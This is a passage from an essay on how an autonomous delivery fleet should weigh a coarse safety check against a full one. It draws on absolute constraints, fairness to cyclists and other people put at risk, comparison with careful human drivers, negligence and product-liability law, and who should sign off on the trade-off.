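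*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues that absolute constraints protect against an AI system's errors. If a system concludes that killing millions of innocent people would produce the best outcome, it is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to have reached a conclusion people should want it to act on, so an absolute ban would improve its behaviour. Designers can apply similar reasoning to themselves. If a company calculates that it should drop the full check outside a school, it has probably left something out. A firm constraint also protects against commercial pressure, which usually pushes estimates towards fewer stops and faster trips.

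The main difficulty is that driving always carries some chance of killing someone. A literal rule against killing might therefore prohibit driving altogether, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes. In the break-even example, even the full check misses one violation a year, so an absolute ban on missed violations would rule out both checks, and probably human drivers as well.

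Barrington proposes calculating the expected breach of duty, rounding it to the nearest multiple of some number, and considering other benefits only when the rounded values are equal. The expected breach from a short drive to the supermarket rounds to zero, so the drive is permissible. A risk of killing a billion people is less likely to round to zero than the same risk of killing one, because Barrington rounds the expected breach and not the probability.

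The result depends heavily on whether one rounds the expected violations for a single turn or for a whole year's turns. For a single turn, the expected number is 0.000001 with the full check and 0.000005 with the coarse one. Both are zero to the nearest thousandth, so the coarse check is preferred for its convenience. For a year, the numbers are 1 and 5 to the nearest whole number, so the full check is preferred however many stops it causes. Barrington suggests taking into account the risk an agent has already taken, so that it can't split one forbidden risk into many permissible ones. For a fleet, this favours limiting the total risk per year.

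A second reply is that absolute constraints can conflict. If stopping might block an ambulance and continuing might hit a cyclist, the vehicle can't rule out both harms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* says that strictly ranked constraints can work in uncertain situations if the surrounding system can manage the move to a safe state. Anyone who defends absolute constraints therefore has particular reason to insist on a well-tested fallback.

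### A say for the people exposed

The arrangement with the lowest expected harm can still be unfair. Suppose the coarse check saves the company's customers some waiting, but most of the violations it misses endanger cyclists who never order anything. Those cyclists get none of the benefit, were never asked to accept the risk, and can't easily avoid it.

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* starts from the principle that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk. Other considerations can override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ordinary traffic arguably qualifies, because most people exposed to its risks also travel by road or rely on goods that do. A less thorough safety check would not qualify if its only benefit were to save the operator money.

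Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, also asks who should define a risk and who should evaluate it. Even the count of missed violations depends on someone deciding, for example, that passing a cyclist at 1.4 m is a violation and that frightening a pedestrian isn't. People who use the street may decide differently from the people who build the vehicle.

The usual objection to requiring everyone's consent is that any one resident could then keep all vehicles off the road, with or without drivers. Public bodies can represent residents instead, but only if someone with the power to refuse permission considers their objections. Commenting achieves little if every agency can treat the comment as somebody else's responsibility, as happened when the San Diego transit operator objected to Waymo.

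### Comparison with human drivers

Supporters of driverless vehicles often argue that the vehicles should be compared with the people who would otherwise drive. Human drivers also check their decisions in a hurry, and nobody proves their plans safe. If human drivers committed eight violations in the same million turns, the coarse check, with five, would be an improvement. A regulator who insisted on the full check might keep human drivers on the road for years while engineers tried to reduce its 20,000 fallbacks, and more people would be hurt in the meantime.

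The comparison depends on which human drivers one chooses. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful drivers would commit only three violations in those turns, a vehicle using the coarse check does worse than they do. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

Human drivers tend to make errors independently, while every vehicle in a fleet may share the same weakness, as in the San Francisco power cut. But the company can correct a fault in every vehicle with one update, which nobody can do for human drivers.

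The public may reasonably expect an autonomous system to be safer than a human driver, not just as safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the tolerable level of risk may be lower for an autonomous system because of public perception or because the first deployment is limited. A human driver may also be the wrong comparison. If the alternative to a driverless van is a cargo bike, the company should compare the van with the bike.

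### Reasonable practicability and unreasonable risk

British law requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In the leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a miner had been killed when an underground roadway collapsed. The court said an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may leave out a precaution only if it can prove that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board still had to support the roadways that needed it, despite its argument that supporting every roadway would be too expensive. By the same reasoning, the delivery company couldn't defend using the coarse check everywhere just by showing that the full check was impractical on quiet streets.

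Gross disproportion makes the break-even test stricter. The law sets no fixed factor, but suppose the sacrifice must be at least three times the benefit. If fallbacks cause only delay, the company may then use the coarse check only if a violation is at most about 1,583 times as bad as a fallback, instead of 4,750 times. Injuries caused by fallbacks count as risk, so a company that can show the coarse check prevents more injuries overall has a much better defence than one that cites only delays.

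American negligence law often weighs precautions against harm more evenly. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the harm's severity. Applying this formula to the two checks gives the original break-even point of 4,750. Courts and juries don't always apply it literally.

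US federal law defines motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and injuries. Two industry standards similarly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448 covers systems that are inadequate even when they work as designed, including those whose safety checks are too coarse. ISO 26262 describes a risk as unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable in its context under society's moral ideas, so engineers can't avoid the moral arguments by citing the standard.

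### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the coarse check passes a turn that injures a cyclist, and the company's records show it knew the full check would miss fewer such turns. In many American states, the cyclist could argue that the full check was a reasonable alternative design and that leaving it out made the vehicle defective. The company could reply that using the full check would have led to more injuries because of its fallbacks. It would need evidence from before the accident to be convincing.

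A record of the calculation can also be used against the company in court. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co. (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The court cited evidence that Ford had put off inexpensive safety improvements after weighing human lives against profits. Omitting the analysis would not remove the alternative design, and it would leave the company with no evidence that it had considered anyone's safety. It is better to compare the injuries expected under each option and to treat savings separately.

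The EU's new product liability rules, which are due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software. They let a court presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. In Britain, when an insured vehicle that is lawfully driving itself causes an accident, the insurer generally has to pay the injured person first and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove which program failed, although the payment doesn't settle who was to blame.

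The people who had the authority to choose the check should be responsible for that choice. If a supplier offers both checks with accurate figures and the operator selects the coarse one, the operator has to justify the decision, but a supplier that understated the miss rate has to answer for doing so. An engineer who warned against the coarse check shouldn't be blamed for a manager's decision to use it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends considering different levels of sign-off for different risks, which would help stop people from treating a decision about serious injuries as just a software setting.

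### When a trade-off can be defended

Together, these arguments support using a cheaper check under the following conditions:

- **It does not increase total serious harm.** The comparison has to include injuries caused by fallbacks and by refusing to act, and it should still hold under pessimistic estimates, because experts make mistakes.
- **Nobody is trading lives for convenience.** Savings and shorter waits can decide between checks that are about equally safe, but they can't make up for additional serious injuries.
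- **The company has tried to avoid the trade-off.** It should first consider lower speeds, other routes and using the full check only where it prevents the most harm, as the Edwards case suggests.
- **A fixed limit applies to the whole fleet's yearly risk.** Limits on single decisions let small risks add up, and a limit that adapts to difficult conditions would relax where people need it most.
- **The people exposed benefit and can object.** No group should carry most of the risk for other people's advantage, and a body that can refuse permission should answer their objections.
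- **The system does at least as well as the realistic alternative.** For a road vehicle, this usually means a careful and competent driver in the same places, with stops and blocked roads included in the comparison.
- **Someone with authority signs the decision and has to revisit it.** The record should give the expected rates of harm and the measured rates at which the company will withdraw the check, so that an injured person can find out who accepted the risk and why.
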